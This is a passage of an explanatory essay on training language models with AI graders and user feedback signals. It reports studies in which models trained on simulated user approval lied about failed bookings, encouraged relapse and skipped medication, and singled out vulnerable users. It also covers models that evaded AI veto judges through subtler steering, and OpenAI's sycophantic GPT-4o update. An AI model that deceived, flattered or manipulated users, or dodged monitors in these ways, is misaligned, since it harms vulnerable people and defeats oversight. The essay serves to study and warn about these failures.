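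Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied errors that nobody had planted. They had three stronger models check the criteria that the training grader newly credited a model with meeting. Those three agree with medical and science experts about as well as the experts agree with one another. In medicine, with GPT-4o-mini as the training grader, the share of new credits that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

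The most common error was to pass a criterion with several parts when the response met only one. A grader that made this mistake with the bicarbonate answer would accept the calculation without the adjusted dose, raising the score from 0.32 to 0.45. Gunjal and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini as the grader in both training and their main evaluation, so part of their 31% gain on HealthBench may come from such errors. They also found a gain of up to 7% on a multiple-choice science test, which is much harder to explain by grading errors.

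A better grader doesn't make up for an incomplete rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues had strong AI judges compare the medical model before and after training with GPT-OSS-120B. Judges with the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the original on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, the trained model gained about one point for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and almost three for conciseness. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded a response for including something, and less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. The model therefore learned to write longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. The physicians' rubrics in HealthBench have a similar but milder imbalance, with 76% of the weight on inclusion.

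These experiments used small models, and AI judges supplied the verdicts on both sides. Still, they give a reason to expect that AI-graded training will produce some answers that are long, look thorough and are partly wrong. Such answers harm users, though the harm doesn't come from the model learning which users respond to flattery.

One simple remedy, from *Rubric Dropout* (2026), is to remove a random part of each rubric at every training step so that the model can't rely on any one criterion. Removing 30 to 50% worked best and hardly lowered the score on the training tasks. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that post-training is robust to erroneous rewards. This is more plausible for random errors, which tend to cancel out over many responses, than for systematic errors, which a model can learn to trigger.

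### What people still have to judge

Human experts have to check an AI grader's accuracy, because another AI grader can share its faults. Suppose a grader picks the same answer as an expert in about 80% of comparisons. Measuring that rate to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 1,540 expert comparisons, which cost $62,000 to $73,000 at 20 minutes each. The developer has to repeat this check for each field and each new grader, but that is still far fewer judgements than the 100,000 it might otherwise buy.

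*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes a model trained on human preferences to write rubrics for research reports. An AI research agent trained on its rubrics did better than agents trained on general criteria written by people or on rubrics from GPT-5. Experts are probably most useful for criteria about what to avoid. Gunjal and colleagues found that machine-written warnings about likely mistakes made little difference to training, and suggested that anticipating such mistakes often takes human intuition and knowledge of the field.

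Judgments of taste are harder to hand over to AI graders. A rubric can ask for an expressive story, but two good editors may disagree about which of two stories is more expressive. General principles don't settle such disagreements. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that people readily endorse abstract principles they have never seriously considered, and may react differently to "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users". The developer needs people's reactions to actual responses, and for a matter of taste the most relevant person is often the user.

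AI graders remove most of the financial reason to train on users' reactions. The smaller developer with $10 million to tune an open model could grade ten million responses with GPT-6 Sol for about $90,000, without waiting for 100 cardiologists. It would need cheap rubrics, most of them drafted by a model, and some expert checking. But a grader has no information about whether a customer's problem was solved or whether he will renew his subscription. A company that earns its money from subscriptions or advertising would want that information even if expert ratings were free.

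## How much a thumbs-up, a return visit or a long conversation tells a developer

Only the café owner knows whether the bank accepted his letter, and he may never tell the model. A developer who wants to know has to infer it from what he does next. The table lists what a chat product can record. (Programming tools can also record whether a user keeps an edit, as Cursor does.)

| Signal | What the developer records | When it arrives | What it applies to |
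|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs | A button press, sometimes with a reason | Within minutes | One reply |
| Regenerated reply | A request for another answer to the same message | Within minutes | The first answer, compared with the second |
| Follow-up message | The text of the user's next message | Within minutes, usually | Usually the reply just before it |
| Conversation length | The number of turns | When the user stops writing | The whole conversation |
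| Return visit | Whether the user comes back within a set period | Days or weeks later | Everything the user has seen so far |

### Thumbs

Users seldom rate a chatbot's replies. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, analysed nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant that Google built for its own programmers. The 372 users wrote about 36,000 messages and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to about 200 of the exchanges, or 0.6%. In 2022, users of a public chatbot voted on 4.8% of its messages, according to *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023). Still, about three-quarters of the 526 users surveyed in *Constraining Participation* (2024) had given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down at some point. Of the 78 who explained why they hadn't given feedback, 27 didn't know they could.

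The few users who vote may not represent the rest. Users of the 2022 chatbot gave a thumbs-up to 2.6% of its messages and a thumbs-down to 2.2%, so 54% of the votes were positive. If pleased and displeased users were equally likely to vote, 54% of the messages pleased their readers. But the same votes would result if 80% of the messages pleased their readers and displeased users were 3.4 times as likely to vote, or if 30% did and pleased users were 2.8 times as likely to vote. This is selection bias, which arises when a user's opinion affects whether the developer hears it.

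Users may also like replies that harm them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that conversations with the potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions had a higher share of thumbs-ups among their votes than conversations overall. Users whose beliefs had actually been distorted still voted more favourably than average, but those whose value judgments or actions had been distorted voted much less favourably. Perhaps people notice a regrettable action sooner than a false belief. If so, votes would reveal some harms but not those the user can't see.

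### Regenerated replies and follow-up messages

A user who asks for another answer may dislike the first one, or may want, for example, a second poem to choose from. If the user then continues from one of the two, the developer gets a comparison between two answers to the same request, which is the kind of data paid raters produce.

Users often explain what they want in their next message. For *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, a Meta study, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o sort the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. In 26.5% of the messages, the user tried again, refining the request or commenting on the answer. Another 4.8% just repeated the request, which is the closest thing in these logs to pressing a regenerate button. Only 1.25% expressed praise.

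A follow-up is also more specific than a vote, since it often says what to change. But the request may be at fault. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. A model that learned from this to make every pasta recipe vegan would serve most people worse. A language model used in the study judged that 47.9% of comments should apply to everyone who makes the same request. A human annotator reviewed 165 of these judgments and agreed with 86%.

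Praise can mean different things in different products. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, a dataset of conversations from a site where people test and compare chat models. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, the prompts that led to praise were of lower quality than randomly chosen ones. Many were attempts to get a model to break its safety rules, and the users praised it for going along. In WildChat, the prompts that led to praise were the best on average.

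### Conversation length and return visits

In the Google logs, conversations in which the user sounded unhappy lasted about ten turns, compared with six for happy ones and four for neutral ones. A developer who rewarded length in that product would have rewarded many conversations that were going badly. Longer conversations also give users more chances to complain, which accounts for some of the difference. *Data-Efficient Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2020) found that longer conversations in Amazon's 2017 contest for voice chatbots contained more spoken praise but also, almost as consistently, more spoken criticism. Fewer than half of the contest conversations received a rating, and those ratings didn't correlate with what the users had said.

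Return visits take much longer to observe. Nam and colleagues compared the tone of each user's messages over four weeks with whether that user came back in the next four. The correlation was 0.15, so tone accounted for only about 2% of the variation in who returned. People stop using a coding assistant for many other reasons, such as the end of a project. The average user in the sample sent about 43 messages in four weeks, so a developer who relies on return visits gets only one yes-or-no signal for about forty replies, and gets it a month late.

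A developer could try to work out which replies deserve the credit. *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a second model to divide a conversation's final score among its turns. This worked better than giving every turn the same credit in mathematics tutoring, document writing and medical advice. But a language model played the user, and each conversation had a definite end and a score. Return visits have neither, though a drop in them may reflect a slow loss of trust that no other signal in the table would pick up.

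### Why silence is not a bad rating

Many implicit signals record only approval. A user who copies an answer probably liked it, but one who doesn't copy it may have been satisfied by reading it. Such data therefore contain no replies that the developer knows the user disliked.

Suppose that 60% of a model's factual answers and 60% of its conversational replies satisfy their readers. Only satisfied readers copy replies, and they copy half of the factual answers but 5% of the conversational replies. Overall, 30% of the factual answers and 3% of the conversational replies are copied. A reward model that counts every uncopied reply as a failure would learn that factual answers are ten times as good, but 43% of the uncopied factual answers and 59% of the uncopied conversational replies satisfied their readers.

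Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, try to correct for this with a method called ImplicitRM. For each reply, it estimates the probability that the user liked it and the probability that he would act on a reply he liked, for example by copying it. It uses these to calculate how likely it is that the user of an uncopied reply liked it but doesn't copy replies, disliked it but would have copied a good one, or disliked it and wouldn't have copied a good one either. It then updates the two estimates to fit these results and repeats the process.

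The researchers used three datasets with explicit ratings to simulate users who acted on only some of the replies they liked. They then tested how well a reward model trained on the simulated signals predicted the real ratings. The table shows the share of the variation in ratings that each method explained.

| Dataset | Silence counted as dislike | Best earlier correction | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
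| HelpSteer | 12% | 28% | 31% |
| UltraFeedback | 15% | 48% | 52% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 55% | 75% | 79% |

Most of the improvement comes from not treating silence as dislike, a mistake several older methods also avoid. With real users, a copy rate of 30% could mean that 60% like a reply and half of those copy it, or that 30% like it and all of those copy it. ImplicitRM's equations treat the probability of liking a reply and the probability of copying a liked one alike, so they would fit the data equally well if the two were swapped. The proof that the method is unbiased assumes that it identifies the hidden groups correctly. A developer could check that assumption by asking a random sample of users what they thought, which means collecting explicit ratings again.

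### Why a million votes can be worth 25 ratings

Free votes arrive in much larger numbers than paid ratings, but numbers reduce only random error, not bias. If a developer estimates something by averaging *n* ratings, then

mean squared error = bias² + variance / *n*

Suppose half of a model's replies to a certain kind of request are good, and the developer wants to measure that share. A yes-or-no rating then has a variance of 0.25. Users who like a reply vote more often than those who don't, so the average vote is 0.1 too high. The table uses a variance of 0.25 for both votes and ratings.

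| What the developer collects | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 free votes | 0.0125 | 11 percentage points |
| 10,000 free votes | 0.010025 | 10 points |
| 1,000,000 free votes | 0.01000025 | 10 points |
| 25 unbiased ratings | 0.01 | 10 points |
| 100 unbiased ratings | 0.0025 | 5 points |
| 1,000 unbiased ratings | 0.00025 | 1.6 points |

With unlimited votes the error is the squared bias, 0.01. Unbiased ratings reach that level when 0.25 / *n* = 0.01, or *n* = 25, which would cost $1,000 to $1,200 at the earlier price for a 20-minute expert comparison. If the bias were 0.02, unlimited votes would be as accurate as 625 ratings, and if it were 0.2, they would be as accurate as about six. The votes alone don't show how large the bias is. Meta has found four such biases in its own signals. Paid raters have biases too, and if theirs were 0.05, the developer would need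 34 of their ratings instead of 25.

The calculation covers only one average. To get the same accuracy for each of 4,000 kinds of request, a developer would need 100,000 ratings, which would cost millions of dollars. The votes would cover most of those requests anyway.

Votes are also more reliable for comparing two models than for scoring one. If users overrate an old model and a new one by the same 0.1, the bias disappears when the developer subtracts one score from the other, and only the random error remains. Measuring a one-point difference with a standard error of a quarter of a point takes 80,000 ratings for each model. Buying those 160,000 ratings from experts would cost $6.5 to $7.6 million, while a popular product could collect that many votes for free. But the biases cancel only if the two models attract votes in the same way. If the new model flatters users more, the developer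 can't tell from the votes whether the extra approval reflects a better model.

Pooling feedback from many users helps when their biases point in different directions. If 100 groups of users each have an independent bias of about 0.1, the bias of their average is about 0.01. Averaging doesn't reduce a tendency that the groups share, such as liking praise. Jin and colleagues found that training on conversations from 1,268 users worked better than training on the same amount of data from ten heavy users. This may be because individual quirks cancelled out, though the larger group's requests may also have been more varied.

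A developer can also use a small number of expert ratings to correct a signal that exists for every conversation, such as the tone of the user's messages. Experts rate 100 conversations chosen at random, and the developer adjusts the signal's overall average by the average difference between the ratings and the signal in those 100. If the two disagree in 10% of cases, the corrected estimate is as accurate as one from at least 250 expert ratings alone. If they disagree in 25%, it is barely more accurate than one from the original 100 ratings. The tone labels in the Google study disagreed with human readers' labels in 25% of cases. Thumbs are even less suitable for this, because almost all replies lack one.

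### What models have learned from chat logs

Researchers have turned public logs into training data in several ways. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) lists, among others, pairs of better and worse replies, satisfaction scores, and models that learn from what the user wrote next. The results depend on what the model learns from the user and who checks it.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of a complaint helps in training. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to requests whose first answers had drawn complaints, either from the request alone or from the request, the first answer and the complaint. They then tuned small open models on 20,000 conversations of each kind. For comparison, they used new answers to random requests, and a method that only pushed the model towards replies users had praised and away from ones they had complained about. The table gives the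 results for one of the models, Vicuna-7B, trained on WildChat. MT-Bench has short questions that people wrote for testing, while WildBench has longer, harder requests from real users.

| Training data | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| Praise and complaints as simple positives and negatives | 6.15 | 24.3 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 |
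| New answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| New answers written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 23.4 |

The complaints produced the best score on the short questions and the worst on the hard ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already clear, so a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes may follow the requests less closely. Most of the gain on WildBench came from copying a stronger model, which requires no feedback.

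Jin and colleagues got better results by having Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, revise each answer that a user had criticised, then training it to prefer the revision. An AI judge, asked to predict what the user would like, preferred the small model's answers to ChatGPT's original ones 32.5% of the time before training and 52.0% afterwards. When the model revised the answers without seeing the user's comments, the figure after training was 46.3%, so the comments accounted for less than a third of the gain.

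The gain also depended on filtering the data, and was only about a tenth as large without a quality filter. One part of the filter discarded any revision that a reward model scored below the original, so users' comments could suggest changes but didn't determine which ones counted as improvements. This keeps some of the protection of having raters who are separate from users, but the reward model was also given a summary of the user's preferences and could favour a reply that merely suited them.

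Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that the disappointing results come partly from bad evaluation. They took 1,000 real comments and had two models revise the criticised answers with and without the comment. The stronger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the comment and 70% without it, and the weaker model in 53% with it and 26% without. They then asked a leading AI judge to compare the two revisions in the cases where only the one made with the comment had fixed the problem. The judge chose that revision 34% of the time for the stronger model and 54% for the weaker one. It tended to prefer changes of style. In their view, user comments contain information that the judges lack.

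The evidence from real comments is weaker than these percentages suggest. A revision counted as a success if it addressed the comment, which favours the version written with access to the comment, and the automatic verdicts agreed with a human annotator's only slightly better than chance. In a second experiment, the researchers had a model plant errors in good answers, so they knew what a correct revision had to fix. The stronger model's success rate rose from 86.3% to 95.6%, but the judge chose the corrected answer only 54.6% of the time. The comments also came from the model that had planted the errors, so they could identify the problem exactly, which real users often can't do.

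This experiment also gives an estimate of how useful a thumbs-down is. Telling the stronger model how to fix the error raised its success rate by 9.3 percentage points, while telling it only that something was wrong raised it by 3.4. For the weaker model, the gains were 31.6 and 10.3 points. A bare thumbs-down was therefore about a third as useful as a full correction, at least for revising a single answer. The study didn't train any models on the feedback.

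### What free data costs

A developer still has to spend money and effort to collect and use these signals, partly to get users' consent. WildChat gave users free access to GPT models in exchange for their logs, so every conversation it collected cost money. The logs from the 2022 chatbot include only users who agreed to share them. Both methods leave out people who prefer to keep their conversations private, who may include those with medical or financial questions.

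At the earlier estimate for GPT-6 Luna of $0.45 per 1,000 replies, a developer could filter a million replies for $450 in computing. The filter's mistakes matter more. Liu and colleagues labelled every user message in 109 conversations and found that GPT-4o-mini detected only 36% of the comments on earlier replies, and that 39% of what it flagged was something else. Newer models presumably do better. Some users also try to mislead or provoke the model. In about a quarter of the 2022 chatbot's conversations, more than 5% of the messages were flagged as inappropriate.

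Collecting richer signals takes more equipment and more intrusive recording. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded the mouse movements of 59 online workers and tracked their gaze by webcam as they read a model's answers. Adding these signals to a reward model raised its accuracy from 55% to 64%. The workers were paid and had agreed to the recording, but ordinary users might not let a chat product watch them through a camera.

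Checking the trained model may be the largest cost. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes an A/B test in which each version of a model answered at least a million prompts. The version trained hardest on users' "Love" reactions received 28% more of them, but the researchers had to read its replies to discover that it had started ending conversations unnecessarily. A developer using AI judges instead might miss real improvements, as Don-Yehiya and colleagues found. They had also hoped to use human judges, but the annotators found the comparisons too hard because the answers were long and many topics required specialist knowledge. Specialists are likely to charge more.

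## Experiments that train a model on its users' approval

When Jin and colleagues trained a model on users' comments, a separate reward model decided which changes counted as improvements. In the founding experiment on training without that safeguard, Williams and colleagues rewarded a model only for pleasing the person it was talking to. The people were simulated, so the results show what such training can produce, but not how often this would happen in a real product.

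### The training loop

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations for conversations of one or two turns. Training then repeated four steps.

1. The current version of the model has thousands of conversations, each with a new opening.
2. A second language model plays the user and rates each reply from 1 to 10.
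3. The researchers rank the conversations by average rating. They label the top sixteenth thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth thumbs-down, and discard the rest.
4. An algorithm called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) makes the replies in the first group more likely and those in the second less likely.

KTO suits user feedback because it needs only a good or bad label for each response. The method behind InstructGPT needs comparisons between several responses to the same prompt, and users normally see only one.

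The label applies to every reply in a conversation, so the training uses conversation credit. The researchers trained the model until its ratings stopped rising, then examined the highest-rated version, which they assumed a developer would choose.

### What the model learned in four settings

| Setting | Turns | Openings | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
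| Therapy | 1 | 76,800 | Encouragement to drink, gamble, steal and so on | To encourage the wish, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking | 2 | 12,800 | Good news, since they couldn't see that the booking tool had failed | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | 2 | 25,600 | The good mood they were in after doing something risky | To leave out the dangers |
| Politics | 1 | 12,800 | Agreement | To agree with any view, including support for violence |

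Before training, the model behaved well almost everywhere except in some advice conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a chef who had given up heroin after an overdose asked whether to take a small amount before a critic's visit, and the trained model told him it was a great idea. In a booking conversation, it told a user it had reserved a table at a restaurant whose system was down.

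In the advice setting, a transplant patient asks whether he can miss a dose of the drug that protects his new organ. The model encourages him to skip it, he feels better that day, and he rates the next reply highly. Crediting each rating only to the reply being rated would probably have weakened the incentive to encourage him. It would have done nothing in the therapy and politics settings, where the user rewards the harmful reply immediately.

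Models trained in one setting sometimes misbehaved in another. The one trained on advice also lied consistently about bookings. The researchers got similar results with Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), compared with Llama's eight billion. They tuned the training less for the Gemma-2 models, so they regard the harm they measured in them as a lower bound.

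### How the model found vulnerable users

Many people who ask a therapist about drinking want help to stop, so the researchers divided the therapy users into "gameable" ones, who reward encouragement, and others, who reward compassionate replies that set limits. Each conversation began with a short profile of the user, like the notes a chatbot's memory feature might keep. Gameable users' profiles described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot.

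Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harm when talking to them, while treating the other 98% much as before. In one pair of examples, a man sends the same message about losing his temper at work and at home. If his profile describes him as independent, the model offers to explore the causes of his anger, but if it describes him as gullible, the model blames his staff and his wife and tells him to assert his dominance.

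The quality of the clue matters a great deal when vulnerable users are rare. Suppose that encouraging harm gains three points with a gameable user and loses three with anyone else, so it raises the average score only if the user is more likely than not to be gameable. Suppose also that 200 of 10,000 users are gameable. If a trait appears in 90% of gameable users and 1% of the others, 180 gameable users and 98 others have it. A user with the trait is then gameable 65% of the time, and encouragement gains 0.9 points on average. If 10% of the others have the trait, that probability falls to 16% and encouragement loses about two points on average.

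The researchers also tested weaker clues, but with half of the users gameable, which makes targeting much easier. (In the example, the trait that 10% of the others share would then be right 90% of the time.)

- With no profile but a fairly obvious difference in the opening message, the model learned to target users faster than it had with profiles.
- When the difference in the message was subtle, it struggled in one-turn conversations but not in two-turn ones.
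- With identical openings, it had to learn from the user's next message. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others.
- When only the user's favourite colour differed, it learned that people who liked red were gameable, and did so faster than it had with profiles that called them gullible. The researchers suspect that the word "gullible" made the model more careful.

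These tests show that the clue can be arbitrary, but not that a model could pick out one vulnerable person in fifty from subtle signs. In a post about the work, Williams and colleagues argue that the number of gameable examples probably matters more than their share, just as a model can learn about Paris even if less than 5% of its training data is about Paris. If 2% of a product's million rated conversations came from vulnerable users, those 20,000 examples would help a model find better clues, if the users' messages contain any.

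### Why standard tests missed the change

The researchers gave the trained models two public tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. The quiz test measures how much a model's accuracy changes when the user hints at an answer. The feedback test measures how much a model's comments on a poem, argument or solution depend on whether the user likes the piece or wrote it. The toxicity score is the share of unfinished sentences for which at least one of 25 completions is toxic. Lower scores are better. The figures come from the published version by Williams and colleagues.

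| Model | Quiz sycophancy | Feedback sycophancy | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy, with safety data added | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Politics | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

The model that lied about bookings scored exactly the same as the original, and the one that targeted 2% of its therapy users scored slightly better. A quiz question contains nothing to suggest that the person asking is lonely or easily led, so it doesn't trigger the behaviour. Even a test made of therapy conversations would show little on average, because if the model harmed every gameable user and nobody else, the overall rate of harm would be 2%.

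One remedy is to add the profile of a vulnerable user to each test question. The researchers expected this to raise the scores and take little effort. But a tester has to know which details to put in the profile, and someone outside the company wouldn't have the training conversations to learn them from.

Tests with real people can measure both whether a model attempts manipulation and whether it works. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes such experiments on public policy, finance and health in the United States, Britain and India. Such tests could still miss manipulation aimed at a small group of users, since a random sample of 100 people has a 13% chance of including nobody from a 2% minority.

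Reading the model's reasoning didn't reliably expose the problem either. The researchers had a therapy model write out its reasoning before replying, which it had never done in training. It nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user and only occasionally wrote openly about exploiting them, so a monitor that looked only for bad intentions would have passed most of the reasoning. The prompt pressed the model very hard to explain its motives, so the reasoning may not reflect what produced the reply.

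### Why safety data and AI vetoes often failed

Developers could try to keep the benefits of user feedback by mixing in safety training. The researchers added human preference data on harmlessness, including Anthropic's, to every training round, up to 75% of the total. Harm fell slightly in some settings. In the therapy setting, the model stayed harmful but scored better than the original model on all three public tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have concluded that the safety data had worked.

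They also had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations selected for training and veto the harmful ones. They tried a general instruction, a list of principles, a five-point harm scale, and a version that used vetoed replies as bad examples. Vetoes often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best, and the benefits of the five-point scale and the bad examples did not add up when the two were combined.

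In the therapy and politics settings, the judge flagged most of the harmful conversations, but the model became harmful anyway. Suppose the judge removes anything above 2 on the harm scale, and users give a reply at 1.2 a rating of 5 and one at 1.8 a rating of 6. Training moves the model towards 1.8 and beyond, because the more harmful reply got the higher rating. Once the model passes 2, the judge removes its replies, but that doesn't push the model back. In the therapy setting, the share of conversations the judge removed eventually approached 100%.

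The judge failed differently in the booking setting. It caught the lies, so the model learned to discourage people from booking. When a user who wanted a film festival pass wondered whether subtitles would tire him, the model said they could and suggested he might try a shorter film first. The judge didn't flag this, although the researchers had told it that users couldn't see the tool's errors and that hiding them was deceptive. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk on the work, Carroll compared the process to "whack a mole", because each detector removes one form of manipulation but leaves the incentive for a subtler one.

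A listener asked whether a developer could identify gameable users and leave them out of training. Carroll thought the model might already contain the necessary information, but said he would have to think more about it. Excluding them might help in the therapy setting, but it wouldn't help with bookings, because every user there was gameable.

### How much this says about real products

The researchers accept that parts of the set-up are unrealistic, because the booking tool always failed and risky choices always went well in the short run. They say they wanted to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible conditions, and that measuring how often it does would take experiments with real users. They didn't run any because repeatedly releasing the models would have been expensive and possibly unethical.

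They also argue that the results matter if even a few real users give gameable feedback, which they think could happen because people like validation, rate replies before the consequences arrive, and can't see everything the model did, and because some may try to corrupt it. In support of the last reason, *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) found that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users could make a model spread false information. The argument is weaker for the rare, vulnerable therapy user, because the profiles in the 2% experiment made it almost obvious who was gameable.

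The simulated feedback also covered every reply, and the labels followed the ratings exactly, whereas real users seldom vote. Sparse, noisy votes would slow the learning but still favour replies that users liked for bad reasons. The researchers expect better training algorithms to make manipulation more effective, which is plausible if the incentive stays the same. Their models were far smaller than today's leading ones, though, and a larger model could be better both at reading people and at recognising harmful replies.

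A greater difference is that the reward for each reply came from user approval alone. Adding safety examples is a poor substitute for a second score, because they come from other conversations, while in a normal mixed reward a separate rater scores the same reply as the user. In the café example, praise gains three points from the owner and loses three with a separate rater, so it raises the total reward only if the owner's score has more than half the weight. A rater would penalize advice to take heroin even more heavily.

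But this protection depends on the rater noticing the harm. If she sees nothing wrong with the remark about subtitles and scores it like an honest reply, even a small weight on the user's approval will reinforce it. Mixed rewards should therefore prevent the worst therapy replies more reliably than they prevent subtle steering. They don't always prevent flattery either. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew flattered users even though its training included several other reward signals.

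Williams and colleagues also write that the best-known real cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do something very harmful happened on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback, including one run by Chai Research. They think the training could have contributed. But the same platforms offer companionship, which may attract more vulnerable people, and the researchers mention another prominent case on a platform that isn't publicly known to train this way.

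### Later experiments with simulated audiences

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win over audiences instead of individual chat partners. The models wrote sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts based on real products, candidates and news stories, under instructions to stay truthful. For each product, candidate or story, GPT-4o-mini played 20 people with different personalities, who chose between two messages. The researchers trained the models to imitate the message the majority chose. In a second version, they also trained them to predict what the audience members had thought of the messages.

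This second version gave the following rates of harmful content, as judged by GPT-4o.

| Behaviour | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Populist campaign rhetoric | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Disinformation in campaign messages | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
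| Encouraging unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, but most of the changes are small. If each rate comes from one message about each of the 1,024 test items, only the rise in Qwen's social media disinformation rate is clearly larger than chance, at about four standard errors. The next largest change, at about two standard errors, is the fall in Llama's rate for the same task. Nine or more rises would occur by chance about 1% of the time if the ten rates were independent, but they aren't fully independent because several describe the same messages.

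The abstract also makes the trade-off look steeper than it was in some cases, because it pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing from a different version of the training. The version with the 6.3-point sales gain had a 5.7% rise in misrepresentation, from 2.28% to 2.41% of pitches.

El and Zou checked the simulated audience against people. Pitches from the trained Llama model beat the original model's in 55.9% of simulated comparisons, and human participants preferred them in 520 of 925, or 56.2%, so simulated approval was a good guide to real approval in this case. The check didn't cover the election or social media tasks, or whether people noticed false claims. Because the majority of 20 listeners decided each comparison, the experiment also couldn't show whether a model would adapt its tricks to one person.

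*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) doesn't assume that users reward anything harmful. In one experiment, a fixed Qwen3-8B model plays encouraging learners who praise some general feature of each answer and accept refusals without objection, and the researchers use this feedback to continuously update the model that answers them. The paper argues that a model trained repeatedly on its own outputs can become misaligned even if the process looks benign. If that happens with real users, excluding those whose approval can be gamed won't be enough to prevent misalignment.

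### Rating a reply after its consequences

One proposed remedy is to delay the rating. In *RLHS* (2025), a simulated user acts on a chatbot's advice, for example by buying a product. A language model then simulates the outcome, and the evaluator judges the advice after seeing it. Because the evaluator doesn't have to guess the outcome, the chatbot gains less by making the user optimistic. The researchers trained several open models this way as shopping consultants and compared the method with immediate ratings.

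Delayed ratings would penalize the false restaurant booking, because the couple would arrive to find no table. They would help less in the film festival case, since a user who stays at home never learns whether he would have enjoyed it. The simulation also has to run far enough ahead to reach the consequences. The transplant patient felt fine on the day he skipped his drug, so a simulator that stopped that evening would reward the advice.

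### What happened with real users

The evidence from real users is thinner and concerns milder problems. For example, one model trained on "Love" reactions picked up a habit of ending conversations. In *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), Meta's developers judged that models predicting users' thumbs ratings and continued chatting were too easy to exploit to serve as a direct reward, partly because users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. Both examples involve reward hacking, but neither included a test of whether a model had learned to single out vulnerable people. A developer could check its own logs to see whether replies to users who seem dependent or easily led had become worse after training, even if the average reply had improved.

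## OpenAI's use of thumbs-up data in GPT-4o and afterwards

OpenAI's GPT-4o is the best-documented case of user approval changing a widely used product. It was ChatGPT's default model in early 2025, when about 500 million people used the service each week. OpenAI published two explanations within days of the episode, and reporters have since interviewed dozens of the company's current and former employees.

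### The April 2025 update

OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. It later wrote that the new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. According to a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), when one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the model replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

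The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, improved the model's use of memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user from earlier conversations) and used fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also thought the votes probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it generally did so.

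OpenAI's offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none of the ones used to approve launches measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published rules discouraged it. The A/B tests also looked good. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers built many versions of the update, kept the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores, and tested these on some users. The winner was called HH internally. Four employees said users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

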